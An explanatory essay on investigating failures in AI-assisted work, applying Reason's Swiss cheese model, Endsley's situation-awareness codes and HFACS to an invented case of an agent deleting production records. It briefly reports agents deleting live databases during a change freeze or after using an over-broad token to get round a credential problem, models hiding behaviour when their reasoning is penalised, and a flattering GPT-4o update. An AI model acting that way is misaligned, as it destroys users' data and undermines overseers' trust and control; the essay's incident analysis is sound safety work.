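# Investigating failures in AI-assisted work with human-factors error categories

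## What an incident investigation asks and the terms it uses

Incident investigation is the study of an event that caused harm, or could have, to learn how it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Much of its vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, with one another and inside organisations. That discipline developed around aircraft cockpits after the Second World War. Researchers now apply its vocabulary to AI-assisted workflows, in which a person and an AI system each do part of a task. The AI system may give advice that the person accepts, or take action that the person approves or oversees. An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal through tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event that involves the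 use of an AI agent and directly or indirectly causes harm, and it borrows from aviation and systems safety to explain how incidents arise.

### An invented incident

In this invented case, an engineer asks an AI agent to delete expired test records. The company has a test database and a production database, which holds the live data, and the agent's credentials give it access to both. An outdated configuration file labels the production database "staging", the usual name for a rehearsal copy of a live system. The agent proposes to "remove 12,400 expired records from staging". The engineer approves in eight seconds, the 41st approval of the shift. The agent deletes the records, and the company loses production data. The company had removed a second confirmation step a month earlier.

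Real cases resemble this one. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Techzine reported that, according to the founder, the agent was working in a staging environment, ran into a problem with credentials, and tried to solve it with an access token that had a narrow purpose but broad permissions. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on changes, deleting data on more than 1,200 executives. Both accounts rest largely on what the affected customer said, and using an invented case avoids disputes about the facts.

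### What happened, why it made sense, what to change

An investigator of the lost records has to find out what happened, why it made sense to those involved, and what change would prevent a repeat. A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to the others.

To establish what happened, the investigator collects the configuration file as it stood that day, the agent's activity log (the record of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs), the text that the engineer saw, and the database's record of deletions, and puts the events in order. These records show that the agent's proposal matched the file, but the file did not match the real state of the system. They don't yet show why a competent engineer allowed the proposal to go ahead.

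Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher, addresses that gap in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017), which contrasts investigators who treat human error as the conclusion of an inquiry with those who treat it as the starting point. An investigator of the first kind would end the inquiry into the deletion with the finding that "the engineer approved without checking", while one of the second kind would go on to explain the approval by how the situation looked to the engineer.

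Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* calls this the local rationality principle, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their tools, goals, knowledge and limited resources. He illustrates it with ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after take-off from Miami because oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire. Maintenance workers had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. The work card told the mechanics to cap any generator that had not been "expended", but the generators they were removing were "expired", which means something different. Many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from technical English, and no caps were available in Miami.

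The word "staging" plays a similar part in the invented case. The engineer had asked for test records to be removed, and the proposal named a database where test records might well be. Eight seconds is enough time to read that sentence and find nothing wrong with it. Before calling the approval careless, the investigator has to establish whether anything else on the screen could have shown the engineer that the proposal was wrong.

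Investigators can interview the engineer, but it is harder to find out why the agent acted as it did. Researchers call an AI system's internal states opaque because a model produces its output from a vast number of learned numerical values, which nobody can simply read as beliefs or reasons. Its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer, may not reflect what determined the output, and Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for what it writes there can lead it to hide unwanted behaviour. Developers have the same difficulty. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes to the model's training "may have played a part".

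To prevent another deletion like the one in the invented case, the company could correct the file, narrow the agent's credentials, restore the second confirmation, cut the number of approvals in a shift, or tell its engineers to read more carefully. Correcting the file removes one wrong label but leaves the company exposed to the next one. Limiting the agent's credentials to the test database would have stopped this deletion and any other that began with a mistaken name. Telling the engineer to take care changes the least, as an accident in Dekker's guide shows. The pilots of a VIP jet "ignored" a warning light, and severe oscillations during the descent killed seven passengers. The light had been on for four months and there was no checklist on board for dealing with it, so a replacement crew would have faced the same problem.

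The evidence doesn't determine how far back an investigator should trace the causes of a failure. An investigator could trace the outdated file to whoever should have maintained it, then to the workload that kept them from doing so, then to the budget that set the workload. Dekker compares the causes of a failure to cracks spreading through a window, where only the investigator decides when to stop looking. Cedergren and Petersen (2011) also call the stopping point arbitrary in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, a comparison of national investigation boards. They argue that the causes a report stresses depend largely on its investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen.

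### Layers of defence

The best-known set of such assumptions comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) starts from the observation that hazardous technologies have many barriers: devices, procedures and checks meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others depend on people, such as surgeons or control-room operators, or on administrative rules. Reason pictures each layer of barriers as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

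Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers built into the system earlier, sometimes through sound decisions, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time but keep coming until someone drains the swamps where they breed. An organisation can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong.

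In the invented incident the layers look like this:

| Layer | What it was for | Its weakness that day | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Keeping the agent away from data its task did not need | Credentials reached both databases | Latent condition |
| Database labels | Telling test data from live data | The file called production "staging" | Latent condition |
| Engineer's approval | Catching a wrong proposal | Approval in eight seconds, the 41st of the shift | Active failure |
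| Second confirmation | Catching a wrong approval | The company had removed it a month before | Latent condition |

The scheme fits this case well, but an AI agent causes two problems for it. Reason described active failures as unsafe acts by *people*. By that wording, the engineer's approval is the only active failure in the case, even though the agent issued the command. For AI-assisted work, "active failure" has to cover any act at the point of work that triggers an incident, whether by a person or an agent.

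Reason's model also fits the invented case poorly because it treats the holes as lining up by chance. Here, two of the holes probably have a common cause. If the agent took the name "staging" from the outdated file, the same wrong label shaped both its proposal and the engineer's check. A person who sees only the agent's own summary of what it is about to do adds much less protection than a separate slice in a diagram suggests.

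Earlier versions of the model had more room for this. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) traces the model's development and finds that the 1997 version showed workplace factors and unsafe acts feeding into the weaknesses, whereas the familiar 2000 drawing left those pathways out. Perneger also quizzed healthcare quality and safety professionals and analysed the answers of the 85 who claimed to know the model well. Only about three in ten recognised an active error as one of the holes. While 89% agreed that plugging a hole would make the system safer, only 32% agreed that adding a slice would. Restoring the second confirmation step would add a slice. The percentages are rough because the sample was self-selected and the quiz untested. They are still a reason to specify which layer and which weakness one means, since two people who both refer to the Swiss cheese model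 may understand it differently.

If the engineer had noticed the mistake and refused the proposal, the result would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The credentials, the file and the missing confirmation step would have been the same. This is why Reason counts near misses, along with "free lessons", among the material an organisation needs to find its recurrent error traps. AI developers and users are poorly placed to collect near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI and no agreement on whether they count as incidents. The public AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, the OECD's definition requires that harm has occurred, and legal definitions differ again.

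### Judging a decision after the outcome

Everyone investigating the deletion knows an outcome that the engineer could not have known at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past decision by such an outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reports the classic experiments. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were told beforehand which outcome had "really" occurred, though most of them were told a false one. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told of an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

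Knowing the outcome also changed which facts participants thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won found it highly relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won found it much less relevant. An investigator of the lost records could be affected in the same way. The eight seconds and the 41st approval stand out because the data are gone; nobody would have paid much attention to the first forty approvals.

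Trying to ignore the outcome doesn't seem to help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat his work and one successful one. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, which is the closest to an investigator's position.

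Outcome bias, a related distortion, is giving the result too much weight when judging the conduct that came before it. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents with investigation findings, and varied only the patient's outcome. On a five-point scale, ratings of staff responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The rise was smaller, but still present, among people with expertise in patient safety. Participants chose punitive recommendations 42 times in the low-harm versions and 67 times in the fatal ones. Ratings of how important it was to investigate rose more than the responsibility ratings, from 4.09 to 4.73. If the same holds for AI-assisted work, a near miss will get a less thorough inquiry than a disaster with identical causes.

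### What a taxonomy adds and what it can cost

An error taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for sorting what went wrong and why. A good narrative of the deletion can include every fact in the case, so an investigator may reasonably ask what categories would add.

Error categories give investigators a list of things to check. Under time pressure, investigators look where they are used to looking, and a list helps them look elsewhere. With HFACS, a system from aviation, they start at the unsafe act and work up to the organisation. The framework of Ezell and colleagues includes "excessive tool access" among the possible causes of an agent incident, so an investigator who works through it will ask about the credentials even if every witness talks about the engineer. Ezell and colleagues treat each category as a hypothesis and link it to the information that would test it.

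Categories also let investigators compare cases. One company's lost database cannot show whether over-broad credentials are a common cause, but a hundred reports that share a field for access rights could. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy's design determines how far anyone can combine records across systems, countries and years. They also caution that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database therefore hosts several taxonomies, some for causes and some for harms, though none yet covers the whole collection.

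However, investigators may stop inquiring once they have applied a label. Dekker calls this the "illusion that classification is the same as analysis". His examples include two terms that investigators of AI-assisted work are likely to use. He argues that "complacency" is a name for failing to recognise how grave a situation was, and "loss of situation awareness" is a name for failing to notice what later proved critical. Situation awareness is a person's perception of a situation, understanding of it and projection of what comes next. Either label would fit the engineer without explaining the eight seconds.

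Dekker overreaches when he goes on to call counting errors in a database "ultimately meaningless". His own model of good practice is the work of Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones, who reported in 1947 that pilots confused the flap and landing-gear handles because the two looked alike, felt alike and sat close together. Somebody has to group similar errors before a pattern like that can show, and the grouping was useful because Fitts and Jones then asked why the handles were easy to confuse.

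An investigator can likewise treat "complacency" in the engineer as a guess and test it against the approval log for the shift. If all 41 approvals took about eight seconds, whatever the agent proposed, the engineer may have stopped reading, and the next thing to examine is the number of approvals. If the engineer regularly spent a minute on proposals that named production and a few seconds on those that named staging, then the engineer was checking as intended and the label was misleading.

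## Situation-awareness error categories

The label "loss of situation awareness" covers more specific categories of error. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, developed them in the 1990s from a model of how pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators keep track of a changing situation.

### Endsley's three levels

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley describes situation awareness as knowledge at three levels. At Level 1 a person perceives the elements of the situation, such as an altitude reading or a warning light. At Level 2 the person understands what those elements mean for the task. At Level 3 the person projects what will happen next. For the engineer, Level 1 included the name of the database and the number of records. Level 2 was understanding whose data the command would delete, and Level 3 was foreseeing the outage.

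Endsley separates this knowledge from how people acquire it and from the decisions they base on it. An engineer who knew that the target was production might still have made a decision error by approving the deletion, perhaps because of a mistaken belief about company policy. Another engineer might have known nothing about the target but refused because the shift was ending, and the company would have kept its data by luck.

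The model also explains why people miss things in front of them. Attention and working memory are limited, so people rely on mental models, stored pictures of how a system works, to decide where to look, interpret what they find and predict what comes next. An engineer who believes the agent can reach only the test database has no reason to look for a server name. The investigator then finds a gap at Level 1 that began with a false belief at Level 2. Endsley returned to this point in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), which rejects the common reading of the levels as a fixed sequence from perception to projection.

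Endsley includes display design, workload, stress, complexity and automation among the influences on awareness, so an investigator using the model can look for causes in working conditions as well as in the operator's thinking.

### The ten subcategories

Endsley turned the levels into an error taxonomy. *Endsley’s taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, a table in a study of anaesthesia incidents, lists ten subcategories. The cockpit examples below are invented.

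| Code | Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Data not available | No instrument shows that ice is forming on the wing |
| 1.2 | Data hard to discriminate or detect | Glare hides a caution light |
| 1.3 | Failure to monitor or observe data | The altimeter is in plain view, but a radio call holds the pilot's attention |
| 1.4 | Misperception of data | The pilot reads 10,000 feet as 11,000 |
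| 1.5 | Memory loss | The pilot hears a new altitude instruction and forgets it after an interruption |
| 2.1 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The pilot sees an unfamiliar mode light and doesn't know what it means |
| 2.2 | Use of an incorrect mental model | The pilot interprets the autopilot by the logic of another aircraft type |
| 2.3 | Over-reliance on default values | The pilot assumes that the usual runway is in use |
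| 3.1 | Missing or incomplete mental model for projection | The pilot knows the fuel level but can't work out what a headwind will do to it |
| 3.2 | Over-projection of current trends | The pilot expects a climbing aircraft to keep climbing, and it levels off |

Two Level 2 codes are easy to confuse. A person with an incorrect mental model is wrong about how the system works. Over-reliance on default values means the person assumes, without checking, that some detail is as it normally is, though they may understand the system well.

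### What pilots' own reports show

Debra Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy in *Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation* (1996). They searched for the term "situational awareness" in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others. They identified 262 errors in the resulting reports and classified about 76% as Level 1, 20% as Level 2 and just over 3% as Level 3.

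The largest subcategory was failure to monitor or observe data. *Some Aviation Error percentages in Situation Awareness from Endsley's Article* (2019), a set of excerpts on a blog about air traffic control, puts it at 35% of all the errors. In these cases the information was available but the operator did not attend to it, most often because of a competing task. Unavailable data accounted for about 13% of the errors, and hard-to-detect data for about 11%. Forgetting, which the excerpts link to distractions and interruptions, accounted for 8.4%.

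These shares describe what reporters noticed and chose to write down. They don't show how often any error occurs, because nobody knows how many similar flights produced no report. The search term further limited the sample to events that somebody already thought of in terms of situational awareness.

Self-reporting may also distort the balance between "not observed" and "not available". People can report overlooking a reading only if they later learned that it was there. If no display carried the information, they may never find out that it was missing, so the true share of unavailable data could be higher than 13%. Similarly, a voluntary report by the engineer on the lost records would probably mention the long run of approvals, but it would mention the agent's excessive access only if someone had told the engineer about it.

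Voluntary reports are still good evidence that trained professionals make each of these errors, and of the circumstances in which they believe they made them. The proportions are weaker evidence and don't carry over well to other work. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, had two experts independently review reports from a German incident system for anaesthesia. They found a situation-awareness error in 81.5% of the reports, with 38.0% of all reports at Level 1, 31.5% at Level 2 and 12.0% at Level 3. Perception errors (Level 1) account for a little under half of the reports that contained a situation-awareness error, compared with three quarters of the errors in aviation.

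Part of the difference may be real, because monitors in an operating theatre supply a great deal of data and the hard part may be knowing what the numbers mean for a particular patient. Part may come from how the cases were selected, since the German sample did not depend on anyone having used the term "situation awareness". Coders also disagree about which level an error belongs to, which adds noise to both sets of figures. An investigator of AI-assisted work shouldn't assume that most errors will be perceptual just because most were in Jones and Endsley's reports.

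### Coding the engineer's part in the deletion

To code the invented incident, an investigator lists what the engineer needed to know at each step and looks for evidence of whether the engineer knew it.

The first step is the engineer's request that the agent delete expired test records. Whether this request was safe depended on what the agent could access, and its credentials covered both databases. If the engineer believed they covered only the test database, the code is 2.2, an incorrect mental model. If the engineer had no idea what the agent could access, the code is 2.1, a missing mental model. Investigators could determine which code applies by interviewing the engineer or checking any documentation the company gave its engineers about the agent.

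Next came the proposal to "remove 12,400 expired records from staging". The engineer now needed to know which database the command would affect. All five Level 1 codes are possible here:

- The screen may have carried only the agent's sentence, so that the fact was not available (1.1).
- The server's name may have been there in small grey type or behind a collapsed panel, and so hard to detect (1.2).
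- It may have been in plain view and the engineer never looked at it (1.3).
- The engineer may have looked and misread it, which is easy if the two servers have similar names (1.4).
- A colleague may have warned that morning that the configuration file was out of date, and forty approvals later the engineer had forgotten (1.5).

The engineer then had to make sense of the proposal. An engineer who took "staging" in its usual sense relied on a default value (2.3). If the test database had never held more than 3,000 records, an engineer who knew this could recognize 12,400 as a sign that something was wrong. An engineer who saw the number but didn't know the normal size had an incomplete mental model (2.1).

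The last step, the approval, involved a forecast. The company had removed the second confirmation a month earlier. An engineer who didn't know this may have expected a later check to catch any mistake, which would be a gap in the mental model needed for projection (3.1). Alternatively, forty harmless approvals may have led the engineer to expect that the next one would be harmless too (3.2).

Several of these codes can apply at once, and one error can cause another. An engineer who believed that the agent could reach only test data would see the server's name as irrelevant and be less likely to read it. An investigator who recorded only "1.3, failure to observe" would miss the belief that led to it. The wording of the proposal, the eight seconds and the position in the queue don't settle which codes apply in the invented case, because they are compatible with nearly all of the ten.

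### Two screens and two remedies

Suppose the approval screen showed only the agent's sentence and an "approve" button. The engineer could not have learned from it that the target was production, so the code is 1.1, data not available. More training in careful reading would not help. The company needs a different approval screen, one that reads the database's identity from the database server. The agent's sentence repeated the file's wrong label, so a screen that took the database's name from the same file would show "staging" a second time.

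Now suppose the screen also showed the server's full address, with "production" in the middle. The engineer still approved in eight seconds, and the activity log is identical. The code becomes 1.3, failure to observe, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the engineer or remind everyone to check the address.

That remedy may be wrong even if the code is right. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how investigators of military air crashes in the 1940s concluded that the pilot was the cause because they could show that the necessary data were available to the pilot and that other pilots flew the same aircraft successfully. Fitts and Jones traced such errors to the cockpit's instruments as well as its handles. Data can be on the panel and still be hard to use in the time the work allows.

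Forty-one approvals take about five and a half minutes of a shift at eight seconds each, and 41 minutes at a minute each. The company can therefore estimate that following a reminder to check every address would take the engineer about 35 extra minutes. If nobody takes other work away, the eight-second approvals will probably come back.

An investigator can also test whether the address was noticeable. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 air traffic controllers re-creations of real operational errors and asked them what they knew about the situation. Similarly, the company could replay the shift's approvals at their original pace to engineers who haven't heard about the deletion, stop after the approval that led to it, and ask which database the command would affect. If nearly all of them answered "the test database", the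 address was hard to detect, the code should be 1.2, and the screen needs to change. If nearly all of them had noticed "production", the investigator would have reason to ask what was different about this engineer or this shift. People who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they would at work, but the outcome can't influence their answers because they don't know it.

### The objection that the label renames the outcome

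Critics attacked the concept of situation awareness almost as soon as it became popular. Charles Billings, an aviation-safety researcher, wrote a commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference. He argued that deficient situation awareness doesn't cause accidents or anything else, because it is an abstract description of actual causes such as diverted attention or a lack of time to gather data.

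Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, developed a general version of the complaint. They use "folk model" to mean an everyday explanation that has entered science without the usual tests. They identify three marks of such a model: it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, no observation could prove it false, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Their main example is complacency caused by automation, but the criticism extends to situation awareness. They propose that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

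Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, applies the argument to accident investigation. He repeats a circular argument that the psychologist John Flach had pointed out twenty years earlier, in which complacency explains the operator's loss of situation awareness, and that loss is the evidence of complacency. For Dekker, "loss of situation awareness" describes only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. Anyone who knows the outcome can find such a difference, because there is always more in the world than in a person's mind.

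Dekker is more concerned about the consequences for the operator. He reports that 85% of the Australian transport-safety bureau's reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. He describes a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths. A British coroner used the same phrase to describe an American jet crew who bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers. In such settings, a description of what someone knew is treated as a breach of duty. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* raises a similar concern about the term "human error", whose simplicity has helped specialists explain their work to outsiders but may have unintended consequences for safety and justice.

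### The replies, and both sides tested on the deletion

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They define situation awareness as a continuous diagnosis of the state of a changing world, and argue that researchers can check whether that diagnosis is right. They cite many experiments that measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and that distinguish it from performance.

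Endsley's 2015 defence also rests on measurement. In her best-known method, a researcher freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays, asks the operator about the situation and compares the answers with the simulation's actual state. The score can't be a relabelled outcome, because it doesn't require an accident and can be high or low whether the operator performs well or crashes.

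Field data also suggest that operators can make errors even when they are aware of the situation. Durso, Truitt and colleagues (1998), in *En Route Operational Errors and Situation Awareness*, compared air traffic controllers who knew that an error was developing with others who did not. Both groups made errors, and they did not differ in the people involved or the traffic situation. An accident study quoted in *Some Aviation Error percentages in Situation Awareness from Endsley’s Article* found that 26.6% of the cases involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to have adequate awareness. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because here too someone judged the operator's awareness after the event. But it does show that investigators don't automatically attribute every bad result to a loss of awareness.

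In the deletion case, Dekker's objection succeeds completely against a finding like "the engineer lost awareness of which database was the target". The investigator's only evidence for this is that the production records are gone. The finding therefore restates the outcome in psychological language, and no further evidence could overturn it.

The objection does not apply to "the approval screen did not show the server's identity", because anyone can open the screen and check. Code 1.1 breaks the large label down into something observable, as Dekker and Hollnagel asked, and implies nothing about the engineer's diligence.

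Code 1.3 is harder to defend. "Failure to observe" implies that the engineer should have looked at that particular item, but the screen may have shown thirty items, and the investigator picked out the address because of what happened afterwards. A prosecutor would also want this code. The measurements that Parasuraman and colleagues rely on can't support it directly, since nobody paused the engineer's shift to ask which database the command would hit. They do make possible the replay with other engineers, which would show whether competent people notice the address when they have no reason to think it important. Without such a test, an investigator should write that the engineer approved in eight seconds with the address on the screen, and avoid the word "failed".

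### Awareness spread across people and equipment

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues dispute the idea, central to Endsley's model, that awareness exists in one person's mind. Dekker also criticizes this idea, as an old-fashioned picture of the mind as an imperfect mirror of the world, but Stanton and Salmon offer a different account of awareness. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), Stanton and colleagues treat it as a property of the whole working system. People, displays, documents and software each hold part of the information that a task needs, and pass parts of it to one another in exchanges called transactions. Each needs only the information its own role requires, but the pieces have to be compatible.

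In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), published in the same journal and year as Dekker's article, Salmon, Walker and Stanton agree with him that it is a mistake for investigators to blame an individual for lost awareness. But they keep the concept, arguing that systems rather than people lose situation awareness.

On this view, the company had all the information it needed to prevent the deletion. The database server stored its identity as the production server, the access-control settings recorded that the agent's credentials reached both databases, and the engineer knew that the request covered only test records. But these facts were never brought together. The one transaction that mattered, the agent's sentence to the engineer, used a label from the outdated file and omitted the server's identity and the extent of the agent's access. An investigator who follows the transactions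 will examine that sentence and how the agent came to produce it before asking about the engineer's attention.

The designers of a cockpit gauge decide in advance what it will display, and an investigator can look up the design, but an AI agent composes each message anew, so what it includes may vary from one proposal to the next. An investigator might find in the activity log that an earlier tool call had returned the server's real name, so "production" was among the agent's inputs when it wrote "staging". In that case, the information was in the system but unavailable to the engineer. The remedy would be a rule about what every proposal must contain, enforced by ordinary software outside the agent.

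Investigators also can't simply trust the reason an agent gives afterwards for leaving something out, which may be as unreliable as its chain of thought. They can use the log to establish what information reached the agent and what it passed on, which is often enough to trace transactions.

Endsley objects that this use of the word goes too far. In her view, only people can have awareness, and information in a display or a file is not awareness until somebody perceives and understands it. The objection has some force for an AI agent, because describing what the system "was aware of" invites assumptions about its inner workings that the log can't support. An investigator can avoid the dispute by recording who or what *held* each piece of information and using "aware" only for the engineer.

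The distributed view doesn't remove hindsight either. The investigator singles out the server's identity as the missing information because the deletion has shown that it mattered. Thousands of other facts also fail to reach the engineer on an ordinary day, and nobody maps them. But the distributed view is likely to shift blame away from individuals, because "The proposal did not carry the server's identity" describes a fault in a message format, and it would be difficult to prosecute anyone for that.

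### Endsley on teams of people and AI

Endsley has since extended her model to people who work with AI. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) argues that a person who oversees an AI system has to keep track of the system as well as the task, including what the system is doing, how well it can handle the present circumstances and what it is likely to do next. The paper also distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. Transparency gives the person this information during the work. Explainability tells the person how the system reached a result, usually afterwards, and mainly helps by improving the person's mental model for next time.

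An explanation after the deletion would have come too late for the engineer. It might still have corrected a false belief about the agent's access before the next shift, and that kind of correction is a remedy for code 2.2. The remedy for codes 1.1 and 1.2 is transparency, here a screen that shows what the command will affect before anyone approves it.

*Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also by Endsley, is less hopeful about how much design can help. It argues that as AI systems become more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand them and see their limits. An accurate mental model may become wrong after an update. For example, an engineer might have learned that the agent always looked up the server's name before proposing a deletion. If a new version stopped doing so, the engineer's mental model would be wrong, even if the screen looked the same.

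Another of Endsley's ironies is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the sentence the engineer read. "Remove 12,400 expired records from staging" would read the same whether the agent had checked the server or copied a name from an old file. A colleague who hadn't checked might have written "staging, I think". Because the agent's wording showed no such doubt, the approval screen could compare it with the server's own identity and stop the approval whenever the two disagree.

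## Error categories for operators, organisations and AI agents

Endsley's codes describe what the engineer knew when approving the deletion. An engineer who knew which database the command would affect could still have clicked the wrong button or skipped a check that the company required, and neither is an error of awareness. The codes also don't cover the manager's decision to remove the second confirmation. Investigators use broader taxonomies for such causes, and researchers have begun to write them for AI agents too.

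### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason's Swiss cheese model separates active failures from latent conditions. Reason also sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the person has a sound plan but carries out the wrong action, such as pressing a neighbouring button. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person acts as planned, but the plan is wrong for the situation. In a violation, the person deliberately departs from a rule or accepted procedure, usually expecting no harm.

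Any of these could explain the engineer's approval. The engineer may have meant to click "reject" and hit "approve" (a slip), or may have planned to look up the server's address but forgotten after answering a colleague's question (a lapse). The approval was a mistake if the engineer meant to approve, believing that the target was the test database. It was a violation if the company required engineers to open the server's record before approving a deletion and the engineer knowingly skipped that step. The activity log would contain the same entry in every case, an approval after eight seconds.

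Each type of error needs a different remedy. Moving the two buttons apart prevents the slip but not the mistake, which calls for better information on the screen. For a violation, the company has to find out why people break the rule. *Human Error and Accident Causation Theories, Frameworks and Analytical Techniques* (Wiegmann, Rich and Shappell, 2000) summarises a chapter by R. A. Alkov that names three influences on the decision to break a rule: the person's attitude to the behaviour, what the person thinks others expect, and how much control the person feels they have. An engineer might skip the server record because it has never shown anything useful, because everyone on the team skips it, or because the day's other work leaves no time. Discipline might change the behaviour of an engineer who thinks the record is useless, but it would not give more time to one whose schedule is too full.

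In the invented case, a mistake is the most likely error category. The engineer's screen showed a false label, and nothing suggests that the company had a rule that the engineer could have broken.

### The four tiers of HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, HFACS, to specify what the holes in Reason's slices might be. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and organisational influences. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), the edition that the US armed forces use, divides the tiers into 101 codes:

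| Tier | Groups of codes | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Performance or skill-based errors; judgement and decision-making errors; known deviations | 13 |
| Preconditions | Mental awareness; state of mind; physiological conditions; physical environment; technological environment; team communication; training | 51 |
| Supervision | Unit safety culture; supervisors' known deviations; ineffective supervision; planning and coordination | 18 |
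| Organisational influences | Climate and culture; policies and processes; resources; training programmes | 19 |

The groups of unsafe acts roughly follow Reason's types. Performance errors cover slips and lapses in practised tasks, judgement errors cover mistakes, and known deviations cover violations. Investigators may use a known-deviation code only if the person did not intend the bad outcome, which excludes sabotage. *Shield Human Factors Taxonomy and Database* (Stroeve, Kirwan and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar four-layer taxonomy for aviation and shipping, but puts sabotage in the same category as workarounds. Counts of deliberate deviations under the two schemes therefore aren't directly comparable.

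Coding is the third of four steps in the Department of Defense's process. The Department instructs investigators to work out what caused the event, and how the causes influenced one another, before they choose any codes. They then write an evidence-based statement for each code. If they struggle to write one, the code probably doesn't apply. For investigators who follow it, this order addresses part of Dekker's complaint that people mistake classification for analysis. The Department also wants near misses investigated as rigorously as severe accidents, because the same latent failures often contribute to both.

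### The deletion at all four tiers

The table lists candidate codes from version 8.0 for the lost records. The last column shows what an investigator would need to establish before keeping each code.

| Tier | Candidate code | Fact in the case | What to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | AE201, inadequate real-time risk assessment | The engineer approved a deletion of production data | Whether anything on the screen contradicted "staging" |
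| Precondition | PC101, inattention, or PC110, inaccurate expectation | Approval in eight seconds | Whether other engineers would notice the target |
| Precondition | PE202, instrumentation and warning system issues | Forty earlier approvals that shift | Whether approvals had become automatic |
| Precondition | PE205, automated system created a hazardous condition | The agent's proposal carried the wrong name | What information had reached the agent |
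| Supervision | SC102, pace of workload | 41 approvals on top of other duties | What else the engineer had to do |
| Supervision | SI007, failed to identify or correct hazardous conditions | The configuration file was out of date | Whether a supervisor knew |
| Organisation | OC004, equipment change, or OP002, operation not adequately assessed | The company removed the second confirmation | Who decided, and after what review |
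| Organisation | OP006, inadequate program management | The agent's credentials reached both databases | Who granted the access, and why |

The removed confirmation is the clearest example of what the situation-awareness coding left out. In that coding, the removal could appear only as a gap in the engineer's knowledge. If the engineer knew about it, it did not appear at all, although it was just as important to the data loss. In HFACS, the removal belongs to the organisation whether or not the engineer knew about it, and the investigator has to look into who decided on it and whether anyone assessed the risk.

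Under Endsley's scheme, forty harmless approvals may explain why the engineer expected the next one to be harmless too. Under HFACS, an investigator also has to ask who set up the work so that one person approved so many proposals. The engineer may not have been overloaded, since 41 approvals in an eight-hour shift come to about one every twelve minutes, which is light work for someone with no other duties. If other duties filled the time, SC102 fits and the company may need more staff. If the engineer had time but had stopped reading the proposals, PE202 fits better, because the Department of Defense lists alarm fatigue and habituation under that code. The remedy would then be to ask for approval less often, and only when the answer matters.

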